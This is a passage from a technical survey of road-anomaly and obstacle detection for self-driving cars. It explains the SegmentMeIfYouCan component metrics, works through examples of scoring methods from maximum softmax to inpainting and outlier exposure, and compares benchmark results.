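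This problem led Chan and colleagues to add measures that count components. *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024), which introduced a later benchmark, adopted the same measures for the same reason. Pixels that touch, even only at a corner, belong to the same component, so two objects that touch in the image form one component, and an object partly hidden behind a post may form two.

### Matching predictions to objects

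A detector rarely outlines an object exactly, so the benchmark needs a rule for deciding whether it found the object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that the prediction and the object share divided by the number that either covers. Chan and colleagues use an adjusted version, sIoU, which they compute for each true component $k$:

$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat{K}(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat{K}(k)) \setminus A(k)|}$$

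Here $\hat{K}(k)$ is the union of all predicted components that overlap $k$, and $A(k)$ is the set of pixels that belong to other true components. Removing $A(k)$ from the denominator keeps the score from dropping when a prediction also covers a neighbouring object.

In this example, two toys lie side by side on the road, each 10 by 10 pixels, with a 2-pixel gap between them. The detector flags a single rectangle, 22 pixels wide and 10 high, that covers both toys and the gap.

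- The IoU of each toy is 100 / 220 = 0.45, because the other toy's pixels count as an error. With a required overlap of 0.5, the detector would have missed both.
- The sIoU of each toy is 100 / (220 − 100) = 0.83, because only the 20 pixels of road in the gap count as an error. The detector has found both.

If the toys were 20 pixels apart and one rectangle covered everything between them, the sIoU of each would be 100 / (400 − 100) = 0.33, so flagging a wide stretch of road still lowers the score. The rule also works when a detector breaks one object into pieces, because $\hat{K}(k)$ joins them. A ladder of 100 pixels, flagged as two pieces of 45 pixels each, has an sIoU of 0.9. In an example from Chan and colleagues, one prediction covers two real obstacles, and sIoU raises the score of one of them from 21.7% to 68.4%.

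Chan and colleagues give the correct formula for sIoU, but the supplement by Rai and colleagues prints an intersection in the denominator where the union belongs. As printed, that formula would give a value of 1 to any object that overlaps even one flagged pixel.

Chan and colleagues justify the adjustment by arguing that knowing where anomalous regions are matters more for a self-driving car than knowing how many there are. That is reasonable for braking, but less so for software that has to track a dog and its owner as they move apart. Other measures, such as panoptic quality, which researchers use for LiDAR point clouds, do require a method to separate objects.

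### Component precision and component F1

sIoU shows which objects the detector found. To count false alarms, Chan and colleagues calculate a precision for each predicted component $\hat{k}$, which they call the positive predictive value (PPV):

$$\text{PPV}(\hat{k}) = \frac{|\hat{k} \cap K(\hat{k})|}{|\hat{k}|}$$

where $K(\hat{k})$ is the union of all true components that the prediction touches. The rectangle over the two neighbouring toys has a PPV of 200 / 220 = 0.91.

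The benchmark then applies a threshold $\tau$ to both quantities. A true component counts as found (TP) if its sIoU is above $\tau$ and as missed (FN) otherwise, and a predicted component counts as a false alarm (FP) if its PPV is $\tau$ or less. Component F1 combines the three counts:

$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,\text{TP}(\tau)}{2\,\text{TP}(\tau) + \text{FN}(\tau) + \text{FP}(\tau)}$$

At $\tau = 0.5$, the detector with the highest component F1 in the benchmark paper's RoadObstacle21 results finds 211 components, misses 177 and produces 158 false alarms, about one for every two images. Its F1 is 422 / (422 + 177 + 158) = 55.7%. The same output scores 63.7% at $\tau = 0.25$ and 40.1% at $\tau = 0.75$, so the benchmark averages F1 over the eleven thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. This detector's average is 54.2%.

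In the example with the pallet and the ten pieces of debris, F1 is 2 / (2 + 10) = 17%, assuming the detector outlined the pallet well and raised no false alarm. AP was at least 95%.

Obstacle size still affects the score, even though every component counts once. Suppose a detector finds a 4 by 4 pixel obstacle but draws the outline one pixel too wide on every side. The prediction covers 36 pixels, so both sIoU and PPV are 16 / 36 = 0.44. At the seven thresholds from 0.45 upwards, the obstacle counts as missed and the prediction as a false alarm. For a 40 by 40 pixel obstacle, the same one-pixel margin gives 0.91 and no error at any threshold.

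A low sIoU can also hide a useful detection. If a detector flags only the top fifth of a tyre, the tyre's sIoU is 0.2 and it counts as missed at every threshold, even though the detection would have given the car an obstacle to brake for. Chan and colleagues separately counted the components in which a detector flagged no pixels at all. These complete misses were most common among the smallest components, so imprecise outlines are not the only reason small objects score low.

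Component F1 and AP can agree closely. Laskar and colleagues fitted a straight line to the two measures across the detectors they tested, and it explained 84% of the variation on one test set and 86% on the other. They suggest that the wide range of anomaly sizes in their data explains the agreement. Part of it may come from comparing very weak detectors with strong ones, which almost any sensible measure would rank in the same order. On RoadObstacle21, however, two detectors in the benchmark paper have APs of 52.6 and 70.3 but nearly equal component F1 scores of 40.2 and 40.4.

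### A threshold chosen with the test labels

AP and FPR95 can be calculated from the scores alone, but component F1 requires a mask, and therefore a threshold. By default, the benchmark calculates the pixel-level F1, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), over the labelled test images for every possible threshold. It then uses the threshold with the highest F1 for the whole test set.

A car can't choose its threshold this way, because nobody has labelled the road ahead of it. An engineer has to fix the threshold in advance using other images, and scores can shift on a wet or cracked road. A component F1 from the default procedure therefore measures how well a detector would do if its threshold already suited the test images, and probably overstates how well it would do with a threshold fixed beforehand. It doesn't measure how sensitive the detector is to a poor choice of threshold.

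The default threshold maximises F1 over pixels, so large objects influence it more than small ones, and a different threshold may give a better component F1. Chan and colleagues varied the threshold and found that for most detectors the default came close to the best component F1. The largest shortfall was 4.1 percentage points, for the softmax detector on RoadObstacle21. They compared only thresholds chosen on the test images, so their results do not show how much a detector would lose if its developers had tuned the threshold on other data.

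AP and FPR95 have this problem too. FPR95 uses the test labels to find the threshold with 95% recall, and AP averages over thresholds that a car will never use. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024) compares methods mainly by component measures because any software that uses a detector has to use one threshold. That argument is strongest when developers choose the threshold without seeing the test labels.

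### Discarding small predictions

After applying the threshold, the default procedure deletes every predicted component smaller than 500 pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and 50 pixels in RoadObstacle21. Chan and colleagues state that they based these limits on the smallest true components, but those have 122 and 18 pixels, respectively. Even a perfect detector would therefore score below 100 on component F1, because the filter would delete some of its correct predictions.

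The filter matters much more on the obstacle task. Without it, the detector with a component F1 of 54.2 on RoadObstacle21 drops to 30.3. At $\tau = 0.5$, its false components rise from 158 to 758, while its misses stay at 177. On RoadAnomaly21 the same detector's F1 barely changes, from 34.5 to 34.4. The most extreme case is a detector that produces 1,528,861 false components on the 100 images of RoadAnomaly21 without the filter and 1,511 with it.

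Unlike the threshold chosen from test labels, a size filter could be used in a car, provided its engineers choose the limit in advance. However, the filter makes the car detect objects later. An object's area in the image shrinks with the square of its distance, so an obstacle that covers 200 pixels at 40 metres covers 50 at 80 metres, and beyond that the filter deletes even a perfect detection of it. Whether this delay is acceptable depends on the car's stopping distance. The measured gain from the filter also depends on the test data, because detecting a tiny object from farther away does not improve a detector's score on RoadObstacle21.

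Chan and colleagues make the whole default procedure optional and encourage participants to submit their own masks, made with other thresholds or more elaborate processing. Two component F1 scores on the leaderboard may therefore measure different things, because one may come from a threshold fitted to the test labels and the other from a mask made without seeing those labels. The second approach is closer to what a car would have to do, but it may well rank lower, so a comparison of component F1 scores should start with how each team made its mask.

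## Methods that learn only from normal driving scenes

Many detectors learn only from normal driving scenes and look for signs that part of a new image does not fit. The network's confidence may drop, its feature vectors may differ from those of the training images, or a picture redrawn from the predicted labels may not match the original. Engineers do not have to guess which objects to expect. However, the edge of a parked car or an unfamiliar road surface can produce the same signs and cause a false alarm.

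Which sign of an unexpected object appears depends on how the network mislabels it. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) shows three kinds of error. The network labels a whole bird as a person, a dog as a patchwork of person, vegetation and terrain, and some boxes on the road as part of the street. Its confidence tends to drop only for the patchwork. Comparing the image with a redrawn one works better for the bird and the boxes, but often fails on the patchwork.

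### Maximum softmax, maximum logit and standardized max logits

The simplest anomaly score is one minus the highest softmax value:

$$s = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

It needs no extra training and almost no extra computation. The tyre pixel with a softmax value of 0.976 for road gets a score of 0.024, so a detector would treat the tyre as ordinary road.

The maximum logit score is the negative of the highest logit, so it keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 7, 3 and 2 have the same softmax values as logits of −3, −7 and −8, but the first set scores −7 and the second scores 3. In *Standardized Max Logits*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) compared this score with the softmax score on one network trained on Cityscapes. On the FS Lost and Found validation images, the maximum logit raised AP from 6.0 to 18.8 and lowered FPR95 from 45.6% to 38.1%.

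Jung and colleagues found that each class has its own typical range of maximum logits. An unknown object labelled "road" can therefore have a higher maximum logit than real pixels of another class, such as train. In an invented example, the maximum logits of real road pixels average 20 with a standard deviation of 3, and those of real pole pixels 9 with a standard deviation of 2.

| Pixel | Predicted label | Maximum logit | Standardized value |
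|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre on the road | road | 12 | (12 − 20) / 3 = −2.67 |
| Real pole | pole | 9.5 | (9.5 − 9) / 2 = 0.25 |

The pole looks more anomalous than the tyre by raw maximum logit. Detecting the tyre requires flagging every pixel with a maximum logit of 12 or less, which includes about 93% of real pole pixels if their values follow a bell curve. After standardization, a threshold that detects the tyre flags only about 0.4% of the real pixels in either class.

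To compute standardized max logits, Jung and colleagues first run the finished network over its training images and record the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the maximum logits for each predicted class $c$. For a new pixel with maximum logit $L$ and predicted class $\hat{y}$, they calculate

$$S = \frac{L - \mu_{\hat{y}}}{\sigma_{\hat{y}}}$$

and use $-S$ as the anomaly score. On the same validation images, this lowered FPR95 from 38.1% to 15.5% and raised AP from 18.8 to 27.6. It added less than a millisecond to a computing time of about 61 milliseconds per image.

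Standardizing corrects differences between classes, but not overconfidence. If the tyre in the example had a maximum logit of 20, its standardized value would be zero, the same as average road. This may explain why the method gained less on the 60 images of RoadAnomaly. Even with Jung and colleagues' extra filtering steps, AP there was 25.8, compared with 24.4 for the maximum logit and 20.6 for the maximum softmax.

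Another extension, ODIN, shifts every pixel value by a tiny amount in the direction that raises the highest softmax value, then runs the network again and divides the logits by a constant before applying softmax. It relies on confidence rising more for familiar objects than for unfamiliar ones. Methods like ODIN, developed for classifying whole images, do not always work as well on pixels. Angus, Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, adapted several image-level detectors to segmentation and found that the best ones for pixels were not necessarily the best for whole images.

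### False alarms along object edges

A pixel on the border between a building and the sky covers part of both. If the network gives these two classes logits of 6.0 and 5.8 and all other classes much lower logits, the highest softmax value is 0.55 and the anomaly score is 0.45, almost 20 times that of the tyre. The score is high because the label is uncertain, even though nothing unusual is in view. Every pole, car and branch has such a border, so a threshold low enough to catch unknown objects also flags thin outlines all over the image.

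Jung and colleagues reduce these false alarms in four steps:

1. They mark every pixel within 8 pixels of a change in the predicted label as a boundary pixel.
2. They replace the score of each boundary pixel with the average score of the non-boundary pixels next to it.
3. They narrow the boundary by 2 pixels and repeat the replacement, for four rounds in total, so that scores from the inside of each region spread towards its edge.
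4. They smooth the result with a filter that averages 49 points in a 7 by 7 grid, spaced 6 pixels apart, and gives the central points the most weight.

Together, these steps raised AP on the FS Lost and Found validation images from 27.6 to 36.6, lowered FPR95 from 15.5% to 14.5%, and increased the computing time to 75 milliseconds. Applied to the maximum softmax or the maximum logit, they worsened FPR95 by 3.2 and 2.6 percentage points, respectively. Jung and colleagues explain that averaging neighbouring maximum logits makes little sense when the same value means something different in each class.

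They also warn that smoothing might remove obstacles as small as noise. Because the filter's points are 6 pixels apart, an obstacle less than 6 pixels wide can contain only one of them. The central point has a weight of about 16%, so when the filter is centred on such an obstacle, the other 84% of the smoothed score comes from the surrounding road. The smallest obstacle in RoadObstacle21 is about 4 pixels wide.

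Jung and colleagues also measured how much false alarms degrade the segmentation of ordinary driving scenes. They set each detector to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels in the FS Lost and Found validation images, applied the same threshold to normal Cityscapes images and counted every flagged pixel there as a labelling error. The overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the 19 classes, was 80.3% without a detector. It fell to 19.2% with the maximum softmax and 26.2% with the maximum logit, but only to 68.7% with their full method.

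### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Engineers can distinguish an ambiguous border from an unfamiliar object by checking whether several versions of a network agree. For an ensemble, they train the same network several times from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network and switches off randomly chosen units during both training and use, so repeated runs on the same image give slightly different outputs.

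A common anomaly score for both is the mutual information. With $M$ outputs $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for a pixel, it is

$$s = H\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely.

For a pixel with two possible classes, if two runs both give (0.5, 0.5), as they might on a border, the average and each run have an entropy of 1 bit, so the score is 0. If one run gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each run has only 0.47, so the score is 0.53. The score therefore rises when runs disagree, but not when they share the same uncertainty.

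In practice, disagreement between versions of a network has not detected unknown objects well. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, tested dropout and an ensemble of four networks, using the variance of the outputs as the score. Both raised many false alarms in irrelevant parts of the image. Di Biase and colleagues write that separating the two kinds of uncertainty reduces the problem at borders, but conclude that such methods do not locate anomalies accurately. One likely reason is that all versions learn from the same images and labels. If every version confidently labels a tyre "road", the score is close to zero.

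Running the network repeatedly is also slow. In the benchmark by Chan and colleagues, Monte Carlo dropout took 19.7 seconds per image on a graphics card from 2016, while a detector that ran the same type of network once took 2.0 seconds.

### Distance from the features of normal scenes

The scores described so far depend on the network's final output, which covers only the known classes. Other detectors use the feature vectors from an earlier layer and measure how far a new vector lies from those of normal training images. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats uncertainty and feature distance as the two typical approaches that work without example anomalies.

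The Mahalanobis distance is the simplest of the distance scores. For each class $c$, engineers calculate the average feature vector $\mu_c$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The score of a new vector $h$ is the distance to the closest class:

$$s = \min_c\, (h - \mu_c)^T\, \Sigma_c^{-1}\, (h - \mu_c)$$

If the features vary independently, this is the sum of squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. Real features have no names, so the example here uses two invented ones to show how the score works. Suppose road patches in the training images have an average coarseness of 2 (standard deviation 0.5) and an average brightness of 5 (standard deviation 2). Suppose also that road is the closest class for every patch in the table.

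| Patch | Coarseness | Brightness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow on familiar asphalt | 2 | 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Tyre | 4.5 | 2 | 25 + 2.25 = 27.25 |
| Cobbled road, absent from training | 5 | 5 | 36 + 0 = 36 |

The shadow scores low because brightness varied a lot in the training images. But the cobbles score higher than the tyre, so any threshold that catches the tyre also flags the whole cobbled road. The distance measures only how unusual a patch is, so a harmless new surface can lie farther from familiar asphalt than a dangerous object does.

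Learned embedding density replaces the fixed bell shape with a more flexible one. It uses a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible transformations $g$ that turns the feature vectors of normal scenes into points following a simple bell-shaped distribution. Training adjusts $g$ to make the normal vectors as likely as possible:

$$\log p(h) = \log \mathcal{N}(g(h)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g(h)}{\partial h}\right|$$

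The second term corrects for how much $g$ stretches or compresses the space around $h$. The anomaly score is $-\log p(h)$. The network's feature map is coarser than the image, so the detector interpolates the scores to the image's resolution.

Fitting the training data better does not solve the problem of new surfaces. Embedding density's AP fell almost to zero on the unfamiliar roads of the Road Obstacles images. Chan and colleagues likewise blame domain shift for the poor results of the Mahalanobis and density scores, particularly on the varied roads of RoadObstacle21.

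Density models can also miss unusual objects. In *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, Shoeb and colleagues cite research showing that a density model trained on one dataset may give higher likelihoods to images from a different one. An obstacle's feature vectors can fall within the range of normal ones because the network condenses the image and may discard what sets the obstacle apart. Shoeb and colleagues therefore compare the likelihoods under a model of free road and a model of obstacles, which requires example obstacles.

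### Nearest neighbours, PixOOD and large pretrained networks

Nearest-neighbour methods assume no particular distribution of normal features. They store feature vectors from normal scenes and score a new vector by its distance to the closest ones. This helps when a class has several distinct forms. If half the training roads have a coarseness of 1 and half have a coarseness of 5, their average is 3, which matches none of them. An object with a coarseness of 3 would get a Mahalanobis score of zero, but its nearest stored neighbour would be at a distance of 2.

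Feature quality matters a great deal. A 2019 nearest-neighbour detector from the Fishyscapes team reached an AP of only 3.6 on the FS Lost and Found test images. A later method, cDNP, applies the same idea to features from transformers, networks that can relate distant parts of an image. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) lists cDNP with an AP of 85.6 and an FPR95 of 9.8% on RoadAnomaly. The two AP values come from different datasets, so better features explain only part of the difference. Shoeb and colleagues point out that cDNP's coarse output limits its use, which matters most for small debris.

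Nayal and colleagues divide the feature vectors of each image into five clusters and flag a whole cluster if more than 30% of its pixels have a maximum logit below 1.5. On RoadAnomaly, the method reached an AP of 50.0 with a network of 256 million parameters and 37.3 with one of 128 million. FPR95 was still 61.6% with the larger network. They suspect that the features of known and unknown objects overlap in complex scenes. They chose the 30% limit because it gave the best balance between detections and false alarms, which can only be measured on images with labelled anomalies.

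PixOOD, by Vojíř and colleagues, is a recent form of the distance approach. It uses features from DINOv2, a network trained on a very large collection of internet images. It condenses the normal features of each class into a small set of representative vectors, so it does not have to store and search every training vector. A new pixel is suspicious if it matches none of the representative vectors well.

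Networks trained on internet images weaken the claim that a detector has learned only from normal scenes. Those images include many dogs, sofas and tyres, although nobody labelled them as anomalies for the detector. This probably explains part of the improvement, because a network that has learned to represent a dog is less likely to give it the same features as a patch of road.

### Redrawing the image from its labels

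Reconstruction methods detect unknown objects through the effects of labeling them wrongly. Older versions used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then restore it, in the hope that they would restore unfamiliar objects badly. Experiments by Lis and colleagues in 2019 showed that autoencoders tend to produce a slightly worse copy of the whole image, including the unknown object.

Their own method, image resynthesis, discards the original picture and keeps only the labels:

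1. The segmentation network labels every pixel.
2. A generator, which has learned from Cityscapes to turn label maps into realistic photographs, draws a new image from these labels alone.
3. A discrepancy network compares the original, the redrawn image and the labels, and gives every pixel an anomaly score.

If the network labels a box as road, the generator draws plain asphalt in its place, and the difference reveals the box. Because the labels contain no colours or textures, the generator may also draw a red car in blue, for example. Subtracting one image from the other would flag these changes too, so the discrepancy network has to learn which differences indicate a wrong label.

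Lis and colleagues train the discrepancy network without unknown objects. They take the correct label map of a Cityscapes image, change the labels of randomly chosen objects to other known classes and redraw the image from the altered map. A car relabelled as vegetation might turn into a bush. The network learns to mark the outlines of the altered objects.

Di Biase and colleagues identify several weaknesses in this procedure. It imitates only objects with a single wrong label, not objects that get a patchwork of labels or blend into the road. It also uses correct label maps with a few changes, whereas the maps the network produces in use contain many small errors. When an object has a patchwork of labels, the generator cannot draw a coherent picture, which makes the comparison difficult.

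Their detector, SynBoost, adds three further inputs to the comparison:

- the entropy of the softmax values
- the softmax distance, which is one minus the highest softmax value plus the second highest
- the perceptual difference, which compares features of the original and redrawn images rather than their colours

SynBoost then takes a weighted average of the comparison result and these three maps. Di Biase and colleagues found the weights by trying many combinations. The confidence measures help with patchworks, and the comparison helps when the network is confidently wrong.

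Di Biase and colleagues also use the void regions of Cityscapes as example anomalies, and they acknowledge that this gives up the advantage of training without any. To save memory and time, SynBoost makes its comparison at a quarter of the image's original width and height, which reduces an obstacle covering 18 pixels to about one.

### Erasing the road and filling it in again

Redrawing a whole street is difficult, and a generator trained on Cityscapes tends to draw the roads it learned from. In *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, Lis and colleagues avoid this by rebuilding only the road, using the surface visible around each patch. Their method, road inpainting, works as follows:

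1. A segmentation network finds the drivable area, which includes everything it labels as road or sidewalk. Regions with other labels also count if the drivable area encloses them completely.
2. The method takes a window of 400 by 400 pixels and erases the drivable pixels in its central 200 by 200.
3. A general inpainting network fills the gap to match the rest of the window. Lis and colleagues did not train this network on roads.
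4. The window moves on by about 60 pixels, so neighbouring patches overlap by 70%, and the process repeats until it has covered the whole drivable area.
5. Each pixel now has about 11 suggested replacements, which the method combines into a weighted average.
6. A discrepancy network compares the original image with the rebuilt one and gives each pixel of the drivable area an obstacle score.

The overlap is necessary because the inpainting network tends to restore an object that is only partly erased. If half of a tyre remains visible, the network continues it into the gap. With overlapping patches, at least one is likely to cover the whole tyre. The average also favours patches centred near the pixel. For a pixel at $(u, v)$ and a patch of width $s$ centred at $(u_j, v_j)$, the weight before normalisation is

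$$w_j = 1 - \frac{2}{s}\max(|u - u_j|, |v - v_j|)$$

A pixel at the centre of a patch has a weight of 1, one 50 pixels to the side has 0.5, and one at the edge has 0.

No patch can fully erase an object wider than 200 pixels. The largest obstacle in RoadObstacle21 has the area of a square about 280 pixels wide, so the rebuilt image may still show part of it. Lis and colleagues suggest adapting the patch size to the distance in future work.

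Lis and colleagues trained the discrepancy network on Cityscapes images with artificial obstacles pasted onto the road. The obstacles were people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs, all taken from Cityscapes and between 10 and 150 pixels in size. Pasting creates sharp edges, which made the network too sensitive to fine detail, so they blurred the images and added noise to imitate rough asphalt. Without the noise, FPR95 on their daylight Road Obstacles images was 14.8% instead of 2.3%.

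Their tests also suggest that the erasing contributes less than the method's name implies. When they gave the discrepancy network two copies of the original image instead of an original and an inpainted one, AP on the daylight images fell only from 84.7 to 81.9. When they kept the erasing but replaced the discrepancy network with a simple colour difference, AP fell to 15.3. Most of the performance therefore comes from training a network to recognise misplaced objects on a road. Replacing the inpainting with an image redrawn from labels lowered AP to 69.9, probably because the redrawn roads looked too much like those in Cityscapes.

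Bad weather reduced the performance of every method that Lis and colleagues tested. The AP of road inpainting with the true road outline fell from 85.4 in daylight to 54.6 on 55 images taken in falling snow. Image resynthesis fell from 34.5 to 19.2 and softmax entropy from 26.2 to 2.9. Snowflakes can trigger false alarms, and a water drop on the lens can hide part of the road. The blur and noise that helped on rough daylight roads worsened results in snow.

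### Diffusion models

A newer reconstruction method, DOoD by Galesso and colleagues, restores feature vectors instead of pictures. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise added to its training data. Nayal and colleagues describe a small network trained only on the features of normal scenes. It learns to move a noisy vector back towards normal ones, and the anomaly score measures how poorly this correction suits a new vector.

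Galesso and colleagues designed DOoD to ignore misleading relationships between neighbouring positions in the training images, and it does not have to generate a realistic street scene. Nayal and colleagues report that it copes well with large domain shifts and list an AP of 89.1 and an FPR95 of 8.8% on RoadAnomaly. On ADE-OoD, a more general image set that is not limited to roads, they list an AP of 63.0 and an FPR95 of 36.5%.

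### Results in 2021 and since

Chan and colleagues tested most of these methods when they introduced the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. Computing times are for the same graphics card, and a dash marks a value they did not report.

| Detector | RoadAnomaly21 AP | RoadAnomaly21 FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 AP | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 component F1 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
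| Maximum softmax | 28.0 | 72.0% | 15.7 | 16.6% | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| ODIN | 33.1 | 71.7% | 21.2 | 15.4% | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.9 | 69.5% | 3.7 | 50.6% | 1.0 | 19.7 |
| Ensemble | 17.7 | 91.1% | 1.1 | 77.2% | 1.3 | – |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0 | 87.0% | 20.9 | 13.1% | 5.5 | 63.6 |
| Embedding density | 37.5 | 70.8% | 0.8 | 46.4% | 2.4 | 10.7 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 25.9% | 37.2 | 4.7% | 9.5 | 1.4 |
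| SynBoost | 56.4 | 61.9% | 70.3 | 3.1% | 40.4 | 2.1 |
| Road inpainting | – | – | 52.6 | 47.1% | 40.2 | – |

On RoadAnomaly21, the ensemble was barely better than random scores, which would reach an AP of about 14. The comparison is not entirely fair because the detectors used different segmentation networks. The maximum softmax score had a more accurate network than Monte Carlo dropout, which may explain some of its lead on RoadObstacle21. Among the methods that learn only from normal scenes, reconstruction methods did best on both test sets. The best detector overall was trained with stand-in anomalies and reached an AP of 85.5 on RoadAnomaly21 and 85.1 on RoadObstacle21.

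At an overlap threshold of 0.25, embedding density found 243 of the 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21, but it also produced 10,972 false components, about 34 per image. Road inpainting found 309 obstacles, more than any other detector in the comparison, and produced 580 false components. The detector trained with stand-in anomalies found 252 obstacles and produced 151 false components.

Many false alarms lie outside the road, where a braking system could ignore them if it had a reliable road outline. The Fishyscapes team's results for the hidden FS Lost and Found test images improve greatly when only the road counts. With all labelled parts of the image included, embedding density has an AP of 4.3 and an FPR95 of 47.2%, according to Jung and colleagues. On the road alone, Lis and colleagues report an AP of 71.7 and an FPR95 of 6.7% for the same method. Image resynthesis improves from an AP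 of 5.7 to 67.0. These detectors raise false alarms across much of the street scene, and scoring only the true road area excludes most of them.

Newer versions perform far better. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, compare recent detectors, including PixOOD:

| Test set | PixOOD AP | PixOOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | 96.4 | 4.3% |
| FS Lost and Found | 93.6 | 0.5% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 88.9 | 0.3% |
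| RoadAnomaly21 | 68.9 | 54.3% |

On FS Lost and Found, PixOOD does better than LARAD, Mu and colleagues' detector, which trains on artificial anomalies and reaches an AP of 77.8. They attribute the gap to LARAD's reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. Even at an FPR95 of 0.3% on RoadObstacle21, PixOOD flags about one normal pixel for every obstacle pixel it finds when set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels.

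The difference between PixOOD's scores on RoadAnomaly and RoadAnomaly21 is harder to explain, since both contain web photographs of similar subjects. But most images in RoadAnomaly21 are new, and in 23 of its 100 images the only anomalies are unusual vehicles, whose features may be close to those of ordinary cars and trucks. A detector that measures distance to known classes would then give these vehicles low anomaly scores. Because they often fill a large part of the image, missing a few could raise FPR95 considerably.

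## Training with stand-in anomalies pasted into road scenes

A detector that learns only from normal scenes cannot easily tell a tyre from an unfamiliar road surface. Other methods show the network example objects during training. Nobody can collect every object that might end up on a road, so these methods use arbitrary ones, such as laptops and clocks, as stand-in anomalies, in the hope that the network will react to a tyre in the same way. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the idea for whole images in 2018 and called it outlier exposure.

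### Making the training images

Most teams take their objects from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined objects of 80 classes. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Discard every COCO image that shows an object of a Cityscapes class, so that the network does not learn to treat cars or people as unknown. This leaves 46,751 images if small photographs go too.
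2. Cut an object out along its outline.
3. Paste it into a Cityscapes training image and label its pixels as anomalous.
4. Train the network to give normal pixels their usual class and pasted pixels a high anomaly score.

With a mask $m$ that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the new image is

$$x = (1 - m) \odot x_{\text{street}} + m \odot x_{\text{object}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

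The earliest method covered below, from Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, mixed whole COCO photographs into the training data instead of pasting objects into road scenes, using 297 for every 2,975 Cityscapes images. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, argued that these photographs contain almost nothing but anomalous pixels, which makes training unstable and removes the street around the object. An image with a pasted object has both normal and anomalous pixels, and a program can generate any number of new combinations of object and scene.

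### Entropy maximization

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk trained their network to be unsure about the COCO pixels. Their loss, which they average over pixels, has two terms:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\left(-\log p_y\right) + \lambda\left(-\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} \log p_j\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for a Cityscapes pixel with correct class $y$. The second applies to COCO pixels, which have no correct class, and averages the loss over all $q$ known classes. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.9 for the main network.

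The second term is smallest when every class gets the same softmax value, $1/q$. For a network with only the classes road, car and pole, it rewards these outputs on a pasted pixel:

| Softmax values | Second term | Entropy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 | 3.02 | 0.12 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.42 | 0.73 |
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The first row is the overconfident tyre pixel from the earlier example. Training pushes such outputs towards the last row. With the 19 Cityscapes classes, the ideal output for such a pixel gives each class about 0.053. The anomaly score is the entropy divided by its largest possible value.

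Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk fine-tuned the whole network. On the Lost and Found test images, AP rose from 46 to 76 and FPR95 fell from 35% to 9%. Accuracy on known classes, measured by average overlap, fell from 90% to 89% on Cityscapes. With a weaker network, overlap fell further, from 80% to 76%, and AP rose less, from 36 to 51.

The retrained network also flags many harmless things. At an entropy threshold of 0.3 on Lost and Found, it missed 191 obstacles and produced 8,068 false components. A second step checks each flagged component with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, using properties such as its entropy, size and boundary. This cut the false components to 290, but it also removed real detections, raising the number of missed obstacles to 308. These counts make the method look slightly better than it is, because one flagged pixel on an obstacle is enough for a detection,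 and the regression learned from other components in the same test set, where many frames are nearly identical.

### PEBAL: an option to abstain

Tian and colleagues gave the network a twentieth class, which it can choose to abstain from the other nineteen. How much abstaining costs depends on the pixel's energy, computed from the logits $z_k$ of the known classes:

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Like the maximum logit score, the energy depends on the overall level of the logits. The logits 7, 3 and 2 give an energy of −7.0, while −3, −7 and −8 give 3.0. Training pushes the energy of normal pixels below −12 and that of pasted pixels above −6.

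The abstention loss for a pixel with correct class $y$ is

$$-\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{a}\right), \qquad a = E^2$$

(The paper prints its symbol for logits in place of the softmax values, but a logit can be negative and then has no logarithm.) Suppose the network gives a pixel 0.05 for the correct class and 0.9 for abstaining. If the energy is −12, as for a normal pixel, then $a$ is 144 and the loss is 2.9. If the energy is −3, then $a$ is 9 and the loss is 1.9. Abstaining therefore reduces the loss more where the energy already suggests an anomaly. Two further terms encourage neighbouring pixels to have similar energies and keep anomalies rare. After training, the energy is used as the anomaly score.

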